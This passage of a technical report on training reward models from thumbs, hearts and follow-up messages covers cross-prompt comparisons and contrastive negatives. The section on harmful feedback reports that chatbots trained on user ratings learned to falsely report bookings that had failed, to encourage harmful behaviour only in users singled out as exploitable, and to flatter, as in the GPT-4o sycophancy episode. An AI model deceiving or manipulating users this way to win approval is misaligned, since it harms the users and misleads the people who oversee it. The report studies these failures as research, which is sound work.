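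Reweighting also needs both labels within each topic. If users dislike every coding answer, those dislikes get zero weight and training ignores them. There are also no dislikes to give more weight if users like every writing answer. At a 99 percent like rate, each dislike counts 99 times, so a single accidental click can dominate. When each prompt appears only once, an overly flexible classifier can memorise which prompts have a disliked answer and give them all a weight near zero, even in topics with both labels. Jung and colleagues make this harder by using a frozen text-embedding model under their logistic regressions.

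Ma and colleagues, whose work on personal writing styles appeared in Section 4, faced the extreme case, because no person's texts carried both labels. If $\ell_-$ is the loss for labelling a text as bad, their correction replaces the average loss on other people's texts with

$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\max\Big\{0,\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{others}}[\ell_-] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\ell_-]\Big\}$$

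where $\alpha$ is the estimated overlap between the two groups' preferences. If the losses are 0.9 for other people's texts and 1.5 for the target person's, an overlap of 0.4 leaves 0.3 inside the brackets and a penalty of 0.5. The price is a new assumption, that other people's texts behave like a mixture of texts the target person would and would not have written.

### Feedback that favours harmful answers

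Balancing the prompts does not help if users reward the wrong answers. When user feedback causes harm, one can test for this by imagining the same user choosing between two answers to the same prompt. If the user would still choose the harmful answer, collecting pairs from users would not have prevented the harm.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with safety training. In each round, the current model talked with simulated users, another language model produced the users' ratings, and the researchers used KTO to train the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

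In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave it good ratings if it encouraged them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Within a few rounds, the therapist learned to encourage the users, and the booking assistant learned to report bookings that had never happened. The chatbot also learned to agree with extreme political opinions.

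The team then changed most of the therapy chatbot's users so that they no longer rewarded encouragement to do harm. Even when only 2 percent remained easy to exploit, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage harm only from them, while giving the other 98 percent appropriate advice. In the terms of Section 2, this behaviour depends on fit, because the reward depends on how the response suits the person described in the prompt. Comparing responses to the same prompt therefore doesn't cancel it, although it does cancel the prompt effect.

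These harms pass the test above. The exploitable user would prefer the encouraging answer in a side-by-side comparison, and the person booking a ticket would prefer a false confirmation to an honest report of failure. Williams and colleagues also blame the imperfect feedback rather than KTO, and preliminary experiments with a variant of Expert Iteration, a different training method, gave similar results. Having someone other than the user compare the answers could help more, since the chatbot usually has no information about a paid annotator and can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

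Outside judgement did not fully fix the problem in their experiments, though. They mixed in examples from two public safety datasets, splitting the preference pairs into individually labelled answers for KTO, but the therapist stayed harmful even when these examples made up 75 percent of the training data. When they used GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling instead. Standard tests of flattery and toxicity often showed little change after training, and none when only 2 percent of the users were exploitable, because those tests seldom include the cues that trigger the behaviour. The main limitation is that all the users were simulated, and their feedback was deliberately unrealistic in some settings.

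OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in April 2025 involved real users. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the model supportive but insincere. In a longer account in May, it explained that it had combined the thumbs-based reward from Section 1 with changes to memory and newer training data. It believes this combination weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

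Neither account explains how the company turned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into a reward, so the prompt shortcut may have played some part. But the tests before release suggest that users liked the answers themselves. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups, and those users seemed to like it. If the company assigns users at random, both groups ask roughly the same mix of questions, so a difference in approval has to come from the answers. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response. If those users had compared answers to the same prompt, they would probably have favoured the flattering ones too.

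### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta's experiment with heart reactions shows both kinds of harm at once. Han and colleagues used the heart scorer from Section 1 as one of three rewards for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared two weights for the hearts with a baseline that ignored them, in an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version:

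| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | — | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The growing use of "bye" is an example of the scorer attributing an effect of the prompt to the response. Users tend to leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. In one example, the model trained with a weight of 0.1 answered a greeting with a farewell. In another, the model trained with a weight of 0.3 repeatedly said goodbye to a user who typed gibberish. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

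Same-prompt pairs would have discouraged this habit, because a user who has just said hello would surely choose a greeting over a farewell. The scorer received up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, so it could have learned that farewells only suit endings. But the old chatbot presumably seldom answered a greeting with a farewell, so the training data contained few examples that would have taught the scorer this.

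The trained models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and the rate of heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Since the A/B test compares similar mixes of prompts, users must have liked something about the new answers rather than the prompts. The scorer was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. A scorer trained on same-prompt pairs judged by the same users might well have those faults too.

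The scorer reached an AUC of 0.85 on later conversations, but some of that may come from recognising conversations in which people leave hearts, rather than from judging the answers. Han and colleagues got better evidence by comparing ten versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average score of each version's answers had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often real users gave it hearts. Since the prompts were the same for every version, differences in average score must have come from the answers.

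In a project at Meta from 2024 to 2025, Nie and colleagues gave such signals a smaller role. They trained models to predict several user reactions, but relied mainly on pairs judged by trained annotators because the reactions remained noisy after extensive filtering. In the end they used only two of the predictions, whether the user would continue the conversation and whether they would leave a thumbs-up, and used them to choose training examples.

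Their pairs also left room for exploitation. For one version of the chatbot, a reward model trained on pairs from user conversations scored the new answers higher 70.7 percent of the time, above the usual 50 to 65 percent. In the A/B test, however, engagement per active user fell by 2.9 percent. Emoji use also jumped, even though the team had removed pairs with large differences in emoji count or length. The team now treats a win rate above 65 percent as a warning.

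### Reading feedback from the next message

Users also give feedback in their next message. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a reward model from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82 percent expressed no clear opinion of the previous answer, 17 percent were negative and 1 percent were positive.

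To find more positive examples, the team counted a relevant follow-up question as a sign of engagement. A language model sorted the follow-ups into explicit rejection, error correction, engagement, explicit satisfaction and a neutral category, which the team later discarded. This left 186,000 single responses, each labelled with a grade from 1 to 4. The reward model learned to predict the probabilities that a response's grade was above 1, above 2 and above 3. The response's score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6.

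Some of these labels depend more on the conversation than on the answer. An explanation of black holes is more likely to invite further questions than a translated sentence, so a scorer could learn to predict engagement from the topic. The team also relabelled about 12,300 neutral examples as positive because the user had approved of another answer on a similar subject within two turns. A manual check supported this rule in 18 of 20 cases, but the rule still applies one reaction to several answers. Leaving out the relabelled examples nevertheless lowered accuracy on same-prompt pairs by about 2 points in both chat and mathematics.

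Complaints about refusals did more damage. When a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, the user often objects, and the refusal gets a bad label. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such labels, or 0.3 percent of the data. With the correction, the smaller of their two models chose a proper refusal over a harmful answer 90.4 percent of the time, up from 28.5 percent without it. But accuracy on harmless requests that deserved a normal answer fell from 97.0 to 72.0 percent. Asking users to compare two answers to the same prompt would not have prevented the bad labels, because a user who wants the dangerous answer would also choose it over a refusal.

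The finished model shows that single labels from different prompts can teach a scorer to order answers to the same prompt. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter version with eight reward models that mostly learned from preference pairs. In each test, the scorer chooses between answers to the same prompt:

| Benchmark | WildReward 8B (%) | Range of the other eight (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 84.8–95.1 |
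| RM-Bench, normal pairs | 78.4 | 71.5–80.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 69.7 | 42.1–62.8 |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5 | 59.2–64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 60.6–64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 59.7–70.2 |

WildReward's best result is on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style. As an explanation, Peng and colleagues suggest that real users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. The base model may also have helped, since WildReward builds on Qwen3 and the other scorers on older models. In a separate experiment with datasets of equal size, feedback from ten times as many users consistently produced a better scorer.

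The team also used the model's scores to train Llama 3.1 8B. They had Llama write eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, then used DPO to train it on the highest- and lowest-scoring answer to each. Llama's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when the team used ArmoRM, one of the eight scorers in the table, to choose the pairs. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so any prompt effect in the scores cancels, and the gain must come from how the scorer ordered the answers.

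Another test is less conclusive. On 948 held-out WildChat answers, WildReward had a much higher AUC than the scorers trained on preference pairs, which Peng and colleagues take as evidence that its scores can be compared across prompts. But the labels came from the same pipeline as the training data, and a scorer that had only learned which topics attract complaints would also do well. Calculating the AUC within each topic would show how much of the advantage comes from the answers.

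## Do comparisons between answers to different prompts help?

A scorer trained on single labels has to infer how an answer to one prompt compares with an answer to another. A developer could instead collect cross-prompt comparisons, in which people judge this themselves.

### Video clips that start in different places

Researchers faced this problem before chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. The start of a clip is like a prompt because it fixes the situation in which the agent acts. The researchers could not reset their systems to an arbitrary state, so the two clips generally began in different situations, which they acknowledged complicates the interpretation of people's choices.

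The instructions for the Atari games were meant to keep a clip's starting point from affecting the judgement. Contractors had to choose the clip in which better things happened and ignore how the player had got there, including how many lives it had left. If the player was already dead at the start, contractors had to treat its performance as average. They could also answer "can't tell", and the team discarded those comparisons.

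With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward, and Christiano and colleagues concluded that their method overcomes the difficulty. But they did not test pairs of clips with the same start, so their results don't show how much the different starts reduced performance. The analogy with chatbots is also imperfect. A chatbot does not choose its prompts, but a robot's actions determine which situations it reaches, so it needs to learn that standing is better than lying on the floor.

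Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, question a broader assumption, that people judge a clip only by the rewards inside it. In one of their examples, a car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, while another car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The second clip contains less reward because of the scrape, but most people would probably prefer it. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge *regret*, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour from its own starting point. When chance plays no part,

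$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[\text{rewards in the clip} + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big]$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward an agent could still collect from the situation $s$.

To test this, they taught people to steer a delivery van around a grid and collected 1,812 choices that 50 of them made between clips. Regret predicted the choices with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for reward alone and 0.69 for guessing. The improvement is modest, and the main analyses combine the values of the start and end states, so they do not isolate the effect of the start state.

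A chatbot's answer ends the task, so the answer's regret is the best possible score for the prompt minus the answer's score. When two answers share a prompt, the best possible score cancels and regret and reward predict the same choice, but they can predict different choices when the prompts differ. In the pool from Section 2, the Bradley-Terry model gave the second function a 62 percent chance of beating the first poem. If the pool contains the best possible answer to each prompt, the poem has a regret of 0 and the function has a regret of 1.0, because it scores 4.5 and the other function scores 5.5. An annotator who judges by regret would then choose the poem 73 percent of the time.

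Asking annotators which response better answers its own prompt pushes them towards judging by regret. A scorer trained on their choices with the ordinary loss would learn how close each answer comes to the best one, which reinforcement learning researchers call the *advantage*. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies what happens when developers treat this quantity as a reward. The mistake is harmless in best-of-n, because advantage and reward rank the answers to a prompt in the same order.

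### Larger gaps and cleaner labels

As Section 1 noted, Sun and colleagues expect annotators to be more reliable across prompts, because the answers differ more in quality. To turn this into a theorem, they write $\xi(\Delta)$ for the probability that an annotator picks the better of two answers whose scores differ by $\Delta$. They assume that this probability is at least one half and that it rises with $\Delta$ but gradually flattens out, as the logistic function does. They also assume that one language model writes all the answers, and that the scores of its answers to any one prompt follow a symmetric distribution with a single peak. This distribution has the same shape for every prompt, but its centre $\mu_x$ and spread $\sigma_x$ can vary. Under these assumptions, annotators are on average at least as accurate on cross-prompt pairs as on same-prompt pairs.

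For Gaussian scores, the proof has two steps. If the two prompts have different centres, the distribution of the gap moves away from zero. Large gaps become more common, which can only raise accuracy. If the prompts have different spreads, the standard deviation of the gap is $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_x$ between answers to one prompt and $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$ between answers to different prompts. With spreads of 1 and 3, the same-prompt standard deviations average 2.83, and the cross-prompt standard deviation is 3.16. Because $\xi$ flattens out, the wide gaps under one prompt add less accuracy than the narrow gaps under the other take away, so accuracy is again higher across prompts.

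The theorem also assumes that an annotator's accuracy depends only on the size of the gap between the two answers' scores, so a poem and a function must be as easy to compare as two poems whose scores differ by the same amount. Accuracy here means agreement with the full scores, including the prompt effect.

Sun and colleagues calculate that annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model label 67.5 percent of same-prompt pairs correctly when the answers to a prompt have a score variance of 1, and 77.8 percent when the variance is 4. If the answers to each prompt have a variance of 1 and the prompts' average scores have a variance of 3, the variance across all answers is 4, so switching to cross-prompt pairs raises accuracy from 67.5 to 77.8 percent. However, three quarters of the variance in the score gap between paired answers then comes from differences between the prompts' averages. Best-of-n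 depends on the remaining quarter, which reflects how good each answer is for its prompt.

We can work out how much a cross-prompt verdict reveals about that quarter. The whole gap and its within-prompt part have a correlation $\rho$ of $\sqrt{1/4}$, or 0.5. Two Gaussian variables with mean zero have the same sign with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{6} = \frac{2}{3}$$

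Even an annotator who never makes a mistake therefore picks the answer that is better for its own prompt only two times in three. With the usual mistakes, the figure is about 64 percent, below the 67.5 percent for same-prompt pairs. Cross-prompt labels contain fewer errors, but they mostly reflect differences between prompts, which best-of-n does not use.

### Learning the prompt effect separately

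A flexible scorer can adjust for the kinds of answers being compared. If it learns that Python answers usually score higher than poems, it can predict that a Python function will beat a poem. A win for the poem is then strong evidence that the poem is good compared with other poems.

This correction has a cost, which a formula in Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, helps to calculate. For a linear scorer, the information that a comparison provides about the weight on a feature is proportional to

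$$(\text{difference in the feature})^2 \times p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the first answer wins. The factor $p(1-p)$ has the same form as the one in KTO's updates (Section 4), so it is largest for an even match and close to zero for a very uneven one. Shen and colleagues compare an uneven pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which says little about how good either of them is.

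In the Gaussian example, this factor averages about 0.18 for same-prompt pairs and 0.12 for cross-prompt pairs. Even if every prompt's average were already known, a cross-prompt comparison would therefore provide about a third less information about a minor feature that differs by the same amount in both kinds of pair.

But answers to different prompts often differ more in features such as tone and level of detail. Two answers that one model writes to the same prompt may be nearly the same in both, so comparing them reveals little about the value of either feature.

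Some of the difference between the prompts' average scores may also come from the answers. If a language model writes clear poems and confusing explanations of code, its poems will have a higher average score partly because they are clear, and cross-prompt comparisons can teach a scorer that clarity is good. The prompt effect in Section 2 excludes differences between answers because it averages the same pool of responses under every prompt, whereas the averages in the theorem cover only the answers that the model writes to each prompt.

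### Tests with simulated annotators

Cross-prompt comparisons worked better overall than same-prompt comparisons in Sun and colleagues' experiments. The conference version of the paper, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025), reports a total of more than 12,000 experimental setups, including those for the classifiers in Section 4. The comparison of pairing methods used the same six language models, two datasets and simulated annotators.

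A language model wrote two responses to each training prompt. One group of scorers was trained on these same-prompt pairs, and another on random pairs of prompt-response items. Both groups had 40,000 labels. The test was again best-of-500 selection, where identifying prompts that usually get good answers does not help. The scorers trained on cross-prompt pairs selected substantially better responses, whether they used the Bradley-Terry loss or one of two kinds of classifier.

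Cross-prompt pairs helped more when the answers to each prompt were closer in quality. The team had a reward model score ten responses to each prompt. In one test, they kept only the two middle-ranked responses, which were close in quality. Reward models trained on same-prompt pairs then often failed to improve on the language model's ordinary output, while training on cross-prompt pairs helped substantially. In another test, the team kept only the highest- and lowest-ranked responses. The advantage of cross-prompt pairs shrank, although they did no clear harm.

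The first result is surprising if cross-prompt labels mostly reflect the prompts' averages, because keeping only middle-ranked responses removes most of the variation within each prompt. The scorers still learned to order 500 answers to a single prompt. In these datasets, the features that make the typical answer to one prompt better than the typical answer to another probably also make an answer better than other answers to the same prompt.

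Sun and colleagues found that two randomly drawn responses differed in score by about as much as the middle-ranked ones did, so the favourable case may be common. But both random responses came from the same language model. A developer can also get more variety while keeping every comparison within a prompt by taking answers from several models, as UltraFeedback did.

A more serious limitation is that the annotators were simulated. An existing reward model scored all the answers on one scale, and the chance of a labelling error depended only on the gap between two scores. The experiments therefore assume, as the theorem does, that cross-prompt comparisons are no harder than same-prompt ones with the same gap. If the existing reward model was trained on same-prompt pairs, its scores also include an arbitrary amount for each prompt (Section 2), and the simulation counted differences in that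 amount as differences in quality.

Shen and colleagues then studied which pairs a developer should label. In each round, they used their methods to select 125 to 1,000 of 20,000 candidate pairs, then retrained the scorer on all the labels so far. In most cases, cross-prompt candidates led to better scorers for the same number of labels, whether the team measured best-of-500 selection or how well each scorer ranked the answers to each test prompt.

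The gain was largest for a method that selects the pairs whose outcomes are hardest to predict with the current scorer. These pairs have the smallest predicted score gaps, and annotators make the most mistakes on them. Large gaps and clean labels are therefore unlikely to explain this gain. The greater variety of features across prompts is a more plausible explanation.

These labels were simulated too. Shen and colleagues say that people's real judgements would have to come from a single score that covers all prompts, and that this score would have to change fairly smoothly from one prompt to the next. For example, changing one word of a prompt without changing its meaning should hardly affect which answers are good. If the score changes abruptly between prompts, what a scorer learns from one prompt may not help with another.

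### Asking people

Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, asked people to make these judgements about summaries of Reddit posts and answers from Anthropic's collection of helpful conversations. Crowd workers who had passed a qualification test saw two prompts, each with one response. They decided which response better answered its own prompt, or said that both prompts were answered equally well or badly. The team asked them to consider whether each response was helpful, natural and accurate. It collected 2,000 human judgements across cross-prompt and ordinary comparisons, with two annotators for each, and many more from ChatGPT.

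Annotators could usually choose between two responses to different prompts when both had won their same-prompt comparisons or both had lost. They preferred one response in 71 percent of these pairs and called the rest ties. In one pair where both had lost, one response suggested a bath for an itchy dog and the other declined to give a chili recipe. The annotator preferred the advice about the dog because it at least answered the question.

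Human annotators agreed with each other less often on cross-prompt pairs than on same-prompt pairs, which does not support the prediction that comparing across prompts makes labels more reliable. For the summaries, agreement was 69 percent on same-prompt pairs and 62 percent on cross-prompt pairs. For the helpful conversations, it was 70.1 and 68.8 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, since the annotators could choose a tie. A person who compares summaries of two different posts has to read both posts, and this extra work may cancel the benefit of a larger gap between the answers.

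Bansal and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using labels from ChatGPT because they were much cheaper. They asked ChatGPT about each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and counted a changed answer as a tie. Their training method, Joint Preference Optimization (JPO), replaces DPO's implicit reward with one based on the joint probability of the prompt and the response:

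$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(x,y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x,y)} = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

The first term on the right is DPO's implicit reward. The second depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a same-prompt pair and JPO becomes DPO. In a cross-prompt pair, the second term remains and can account for the prompt effect. As Section 4 showed, a policy can't raise its DPO implicit reward for every response to a prompt. With JPO, it can fit a verdict in favour of the Python prompt by making that prompt's text more probable, without changing how it answers.

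The table shows how often ChatGPT preferred the trained model's answer to the one in the dataset, over 500 test prompts for each task:

| Training | Summaries: win rate (%) | Helpful conversations: win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 43.8 | 57.4 |
| DPO, same-prompt pairs | 67.7 | 71.7 |
| KTO | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| JPO, both kinds of pair | 72.9 | 75.0 |
| JPO, half of each kind, same total as DPO | 71.9 | not tested |
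| JPO, cross-prompt pairs only | 71.7 | not tested |

JPO's main results use about twice as many comparisons as DPO's, so part of the gain could come from the extra data. For summaries, the extra data cannot explain the whole gain, because JPO still beat DPO by 4.2 points when both used the same amount. Cross-prompt pairs alone did almost as well as the mixture. But KTO came within half a point of both, so the summary results do not show that cross-prompt verdicts are better than treating each answer as good or bad. The helpful conversations provide stronger evidence, since JPO beat KTO by 3.5 points there, although the team did not repeat the equal-data test on them.

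The summarisation prompts all ask for the same kind of work, which makes their answers easier to compare. Bansal and colleagues expect problems when the requests are very different. If one user asks how to cook fried rice and another asks how to steal a neighbour's wifi, an annotator may react to the harmful request rather than to how well the chatbot handled it. They suggest pairing similar prompts.

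### Assuming the verdict

Developers can also create cross-prompt pairs without collecting new judgments. If a dataset already has a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt, they can assume that the preferred answer to one prompt beats the rejected answer to another. Bansal and colleagues did this with UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, a public test of how well models follow instructions, their JPO model scored 1.8 percentage points higher than a DPO model after an adjustment for length.

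Relative Preference Optimization (Yin and colleagues, 2024) also compares the preferred answer to one prompt with the rejected answer to another. Sun and colleagues describe it as comparing answers to identical and similar questions, and weighting each comparison by how similar the questions are in an embedding space. Similarity should help because two wordings of the goldfish request have nearly the same prompt effect, which mostly cancels in the gap.

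The assumed verdicts will sometimes be wrong. In the pool from Section 2, the first poem and the first function are the preferred answers. Swapping their opponents gives two new pairs:

| Assumed winner | Assumed loser | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|
| First poem (4.0) | Second function (4.5) | −0.5 |
| First function (5.5) | Second poem (2.0) | +3.5 |

The first verdict contradicts the scores because the Python prompt has a higher prompt effect, which also inflates the gap in the second pair. The two gaps add up to 3.0, the same total as in the two original same-prompt pairs (2.0 and 1.0).

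This balance holds whenever each prompt supplies one winner and one loser and every answer appears equally often. The score gaps from a scorer that sees only the prompts then add up to zero, so by the convexity argument in Section 2 its average loss can't fall below $\log 2$, and it gains nothing by learning which prompts are popular. Annotators' verdicts don't guarantee this balance, because a prompt with a high prompt effect can win most of its comparisons. Weighting by similarity preserves the balance only if each prompt's winner and loser receive the same total weight.

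The balance also limits what the new pairs can add. DPO starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has the same weight in the gradient. The first update over the whole dataset is therefore the same however winners and losers are paired. Later updates differ, but the new pairs add no judgements to those in the original dataset.

The assumed verdicts can be checked directly against Bansal and colleagues' annotations. When annotators compared the preferred answer to one prompt with the rejected answer to another, they chose the preferred answer 52 percent of the time and the rejected one 19 percent of the time, and called the rest ties. Leaving out ties, a developer who assumed that the preferred answer always wins would have been wrong about 27 percent of the time. Bansal and colleagues conclude that preferences depend on the context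 of the comparison. But many of these reversals can be explained without context, because even if each answer has a fixed score, the loser of one comparison can score higher than the winner of another, as with the second function and the first poem.

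## What do models learn from randomly drawn negatives in contrastive learning?

Contrastive learning trains a model to recognise which items belong together, such as a photo and its caption or a question and its answer, by contrasting each true match with items from elsewhere in the dataset. In this report's terms, those items are borrowed negatives. The method needs no judgements, whereas the assumed verdicts in Section 6 still needed a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt. Developers have trained search engines and image models this way for years, so there is much evidence on what models learn from such negatives.

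### The InfoNCE loss and its best possible scorer

The standard loss, InfoNCE, comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. For each prompt $x$, it takes the true response $y_1$ and adds $N-1$ negatives, which are random responses from the whole dataset:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

The fraction is the probability that the scorer assigns to the true response. The negatives are usually the responses to the other prompts in the same training batch, which add almost no computation because the network has to process them anyway. With a single negative, the fraction becomes $\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$, so InfoNCE is the Bradley-Terry loss. Helm and Gurevych (2026), in *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum*, use the same identity to interpret a Bradley-Terry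 score as InfoNCE.

To find the best possible scorer, write $p(y \mid x)$ for how often a response follows this prompt and $p(y)$ for how often it occurs in the whole dataset. If $y_i$ is the match, it came from $p(y \mid x)$ and all the others came from $p(y)$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(y_i \text{ is the match}) = \frac{p(y_i \mid x)\prod_{l \neq i} p(y_l)}{\sum_j p(y_j \mid x)\prod_{l \neq j} p(y_l)} = \frac{p(y_i \mid x)/p(y_i)}{\sum_j p(y_j \mid x)/p(y_j)}$$

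The second step divides the top and bottom by the product of all the $p(y_l)$. The loss is lowest when the scorer's probabilities equal these true ones, so

$$r^*(x,y) = \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)} + s(x)$$

where $s(x)$ can be any function of the prompt. It cancels for the same reason as in Section 2. *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) states the optimum in this form, and the number of negatives doesn't affect it. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) points out a consequence of the unknown term, which is that nobody can use the trained scores in a formula that needs the ratio itself.

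The ratio measures how strongly a response is associated with a prompt, not how good it is. Suppose people asked for the capital of Australia reply "Canberra" 40 percent of the time and "Sydney" 40 percent of the time, and each reply makes up 0.1 percent of the whole dataset. Both have a ratio of 400 and a score of $\log 400$, or about 6.0. If "I'm not sure" makes up 2 percent of the replies to this question and 2 percent of all replies, it scores 0, however honest it is. The two cities would still tie if an editor partly cleaned the data by deleting nine tenths of the "Sydney" replies, because this would reduce that reply's share of the whole dataset as well as its share of the replies to this question.

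Long responses make the problem worse, because most of them occur under only one prompt. For such a response, $p(y)$ equals $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, so its ratio is $1/p(x)$ regardless of its content. Two goldfish poems that each occur only under the goldfish prompt therefore have the same ratio. A real network scores texts by their features and won't reproduce these ties, but the loss doesn't favor ranking the better poem first.

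The same derivation applies if the negatives come from another distribution $q(y \mid x)$, which then replaces $p(y)$ in the ratio. Suppose the negatives are replies to the same question that annotators marked as bad, and 80 percent of those are "Sydney" and 5 percent "Canberra". The scores become $\log(0.4/0.8)$, or −0.7, for Sydney and $\log(0.4/0.05)$, or 2.1, for Canberra. The correct answer now scores higher because the negatives contain information about quality.

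### Recognising the voice

Van den Oord and colleagues compared different negatives on recorded speech. Their model was given part of a recording and had to pick out what came up to 0.12 seconds later. They then tested how well a simple classifier could identify speech sounds from the model's internal representation. The classifier was right 57.3 percent of the time when all the negatives came from other recordings by a mixture of speakers, and 64.6 percent when they all came from other recordings by the same speaker.

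This is probably because the model can recognize a negative by its different voice, and so can do well without attending closely to the sounds. Drawing negatives from the same speaker removes this clue, much as comparing responses to the same prompt removes topic as a clue. Mixing speakers did not lower accuracy when the negatives also included other moments from the same recording. Accuracy was again 64.6 percent, so some hard negatives were enough.

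### Topic instead of coherence

The best-known case in language is BERT, a Google language model from 2018. It was trained partly on next-sentence prediction, in which it saw two passages and had to predict whether the second followed the first. Half the time, the second passage came from another document. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) argued in *ALBERT* that the model could solve this task by noticing a change of topic. They replaced it with a task whose negatives are the same two passages in the wrong order, so the topic doesn't help.

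They trained three versions of a small model and tested each on both tasks. The last column is an average over five benchmarks of language understanding:

| Extra training task | Detects a random passage (%) | Detects reversed order (%) | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 53.3 | 79.0 |
| Next-sentence prediction | 90.5 | 52.0 | 79.2 |
| Sentence order | 78.9 | 86.5 | 80.1 |

A model trained on next-sentence prediction learned nothing about order, but one trained on order learned a good deal about random passages. Benchmark scores improved by only about one point. *Pretraining with Contrastive Sentence Objectives Improves Discourse Performance of Language Models* (2020) later combined both kinds of negative, using random passages along with harder ones from the same paragraph.

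Chatbot researchers met the same problem when they built models to score conversational replies, which are closely related to reward models. They usually had one real reply to each conversation and took the bad replies from other conversations. In *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) asked people to write bad replies that reuse words from the conversation. For example, after an exchange about doing 30 push-ups in a minute, one such reply suggests pushing up the window.

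The table shows how accurately two scorers separated valid replies from each kind of bad reply, where guessing would give 50 percent. DEB is a version of BERT, and RUBER-Large is an older kind of network:

| Bad replies in fine-tuning | DEB, random test (%) | DEB, adversarial test (%) | RUBER-Large, random test (%) | RUBER-Large, adversarial test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.3 | 66.8 | 82.4 | 68.9 |
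| Adversarial | 86.2 | 82.0 | 64.0 | 90.5 |
| Both | 88.7 | 92.7 | 79.9 | 86.5 |

Training on more random negatives did little to help the model reject adversarial replies. Before this fine-tuning, Sai and colleagues had trained DEB on over 600 million Reddit conversations with random negatives. That raised its accuracy from 72.7 to 84.2 percent on random replies, but only from 58.1 to 59.8 percent on adversarial ones. Word order also had a limited effect on the fine-tuned model's judgments. It accepted 88 percent of valid replies, and still accepted 60 percent of them after the researchers reversed the order of the words.

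Adding five adversarial examples for each of only 100 conversations raised DEB's accuracy at spotting adversarial replies from 45.6 to 70.9 percent. Random negatives also had some value. The DEB model trained on them had a rank correlation of 0.52 with people's ratings of replies from five chatbots. Those chatbots were weak by today's standards, so some of their replies were probably off topic.

Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, looked for ways to make such negatives without paying writers. One method retrieves real replies that share words with the conversation, using a keyword search formula called BM25. Another gives a language model keywords from the right conversation and the history of a wrong one, which produces replies that are on topic but don't fit. They trained a BERT scorer on each kind,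 mixed with random negatives, and compared its scores with 1,500 human ratings:

| Negatives in training | Adversarial test (%) | Random test (%) | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random only | 77.8 | 89.3 | 0.30 |
| Keyword search | 84.4 | 87.7 | 0.31 |
| Generated from keywords | 87.0 | 89.3 | 0.38 |
| Written by people | 91.2 | 88.0 | 0.35 |
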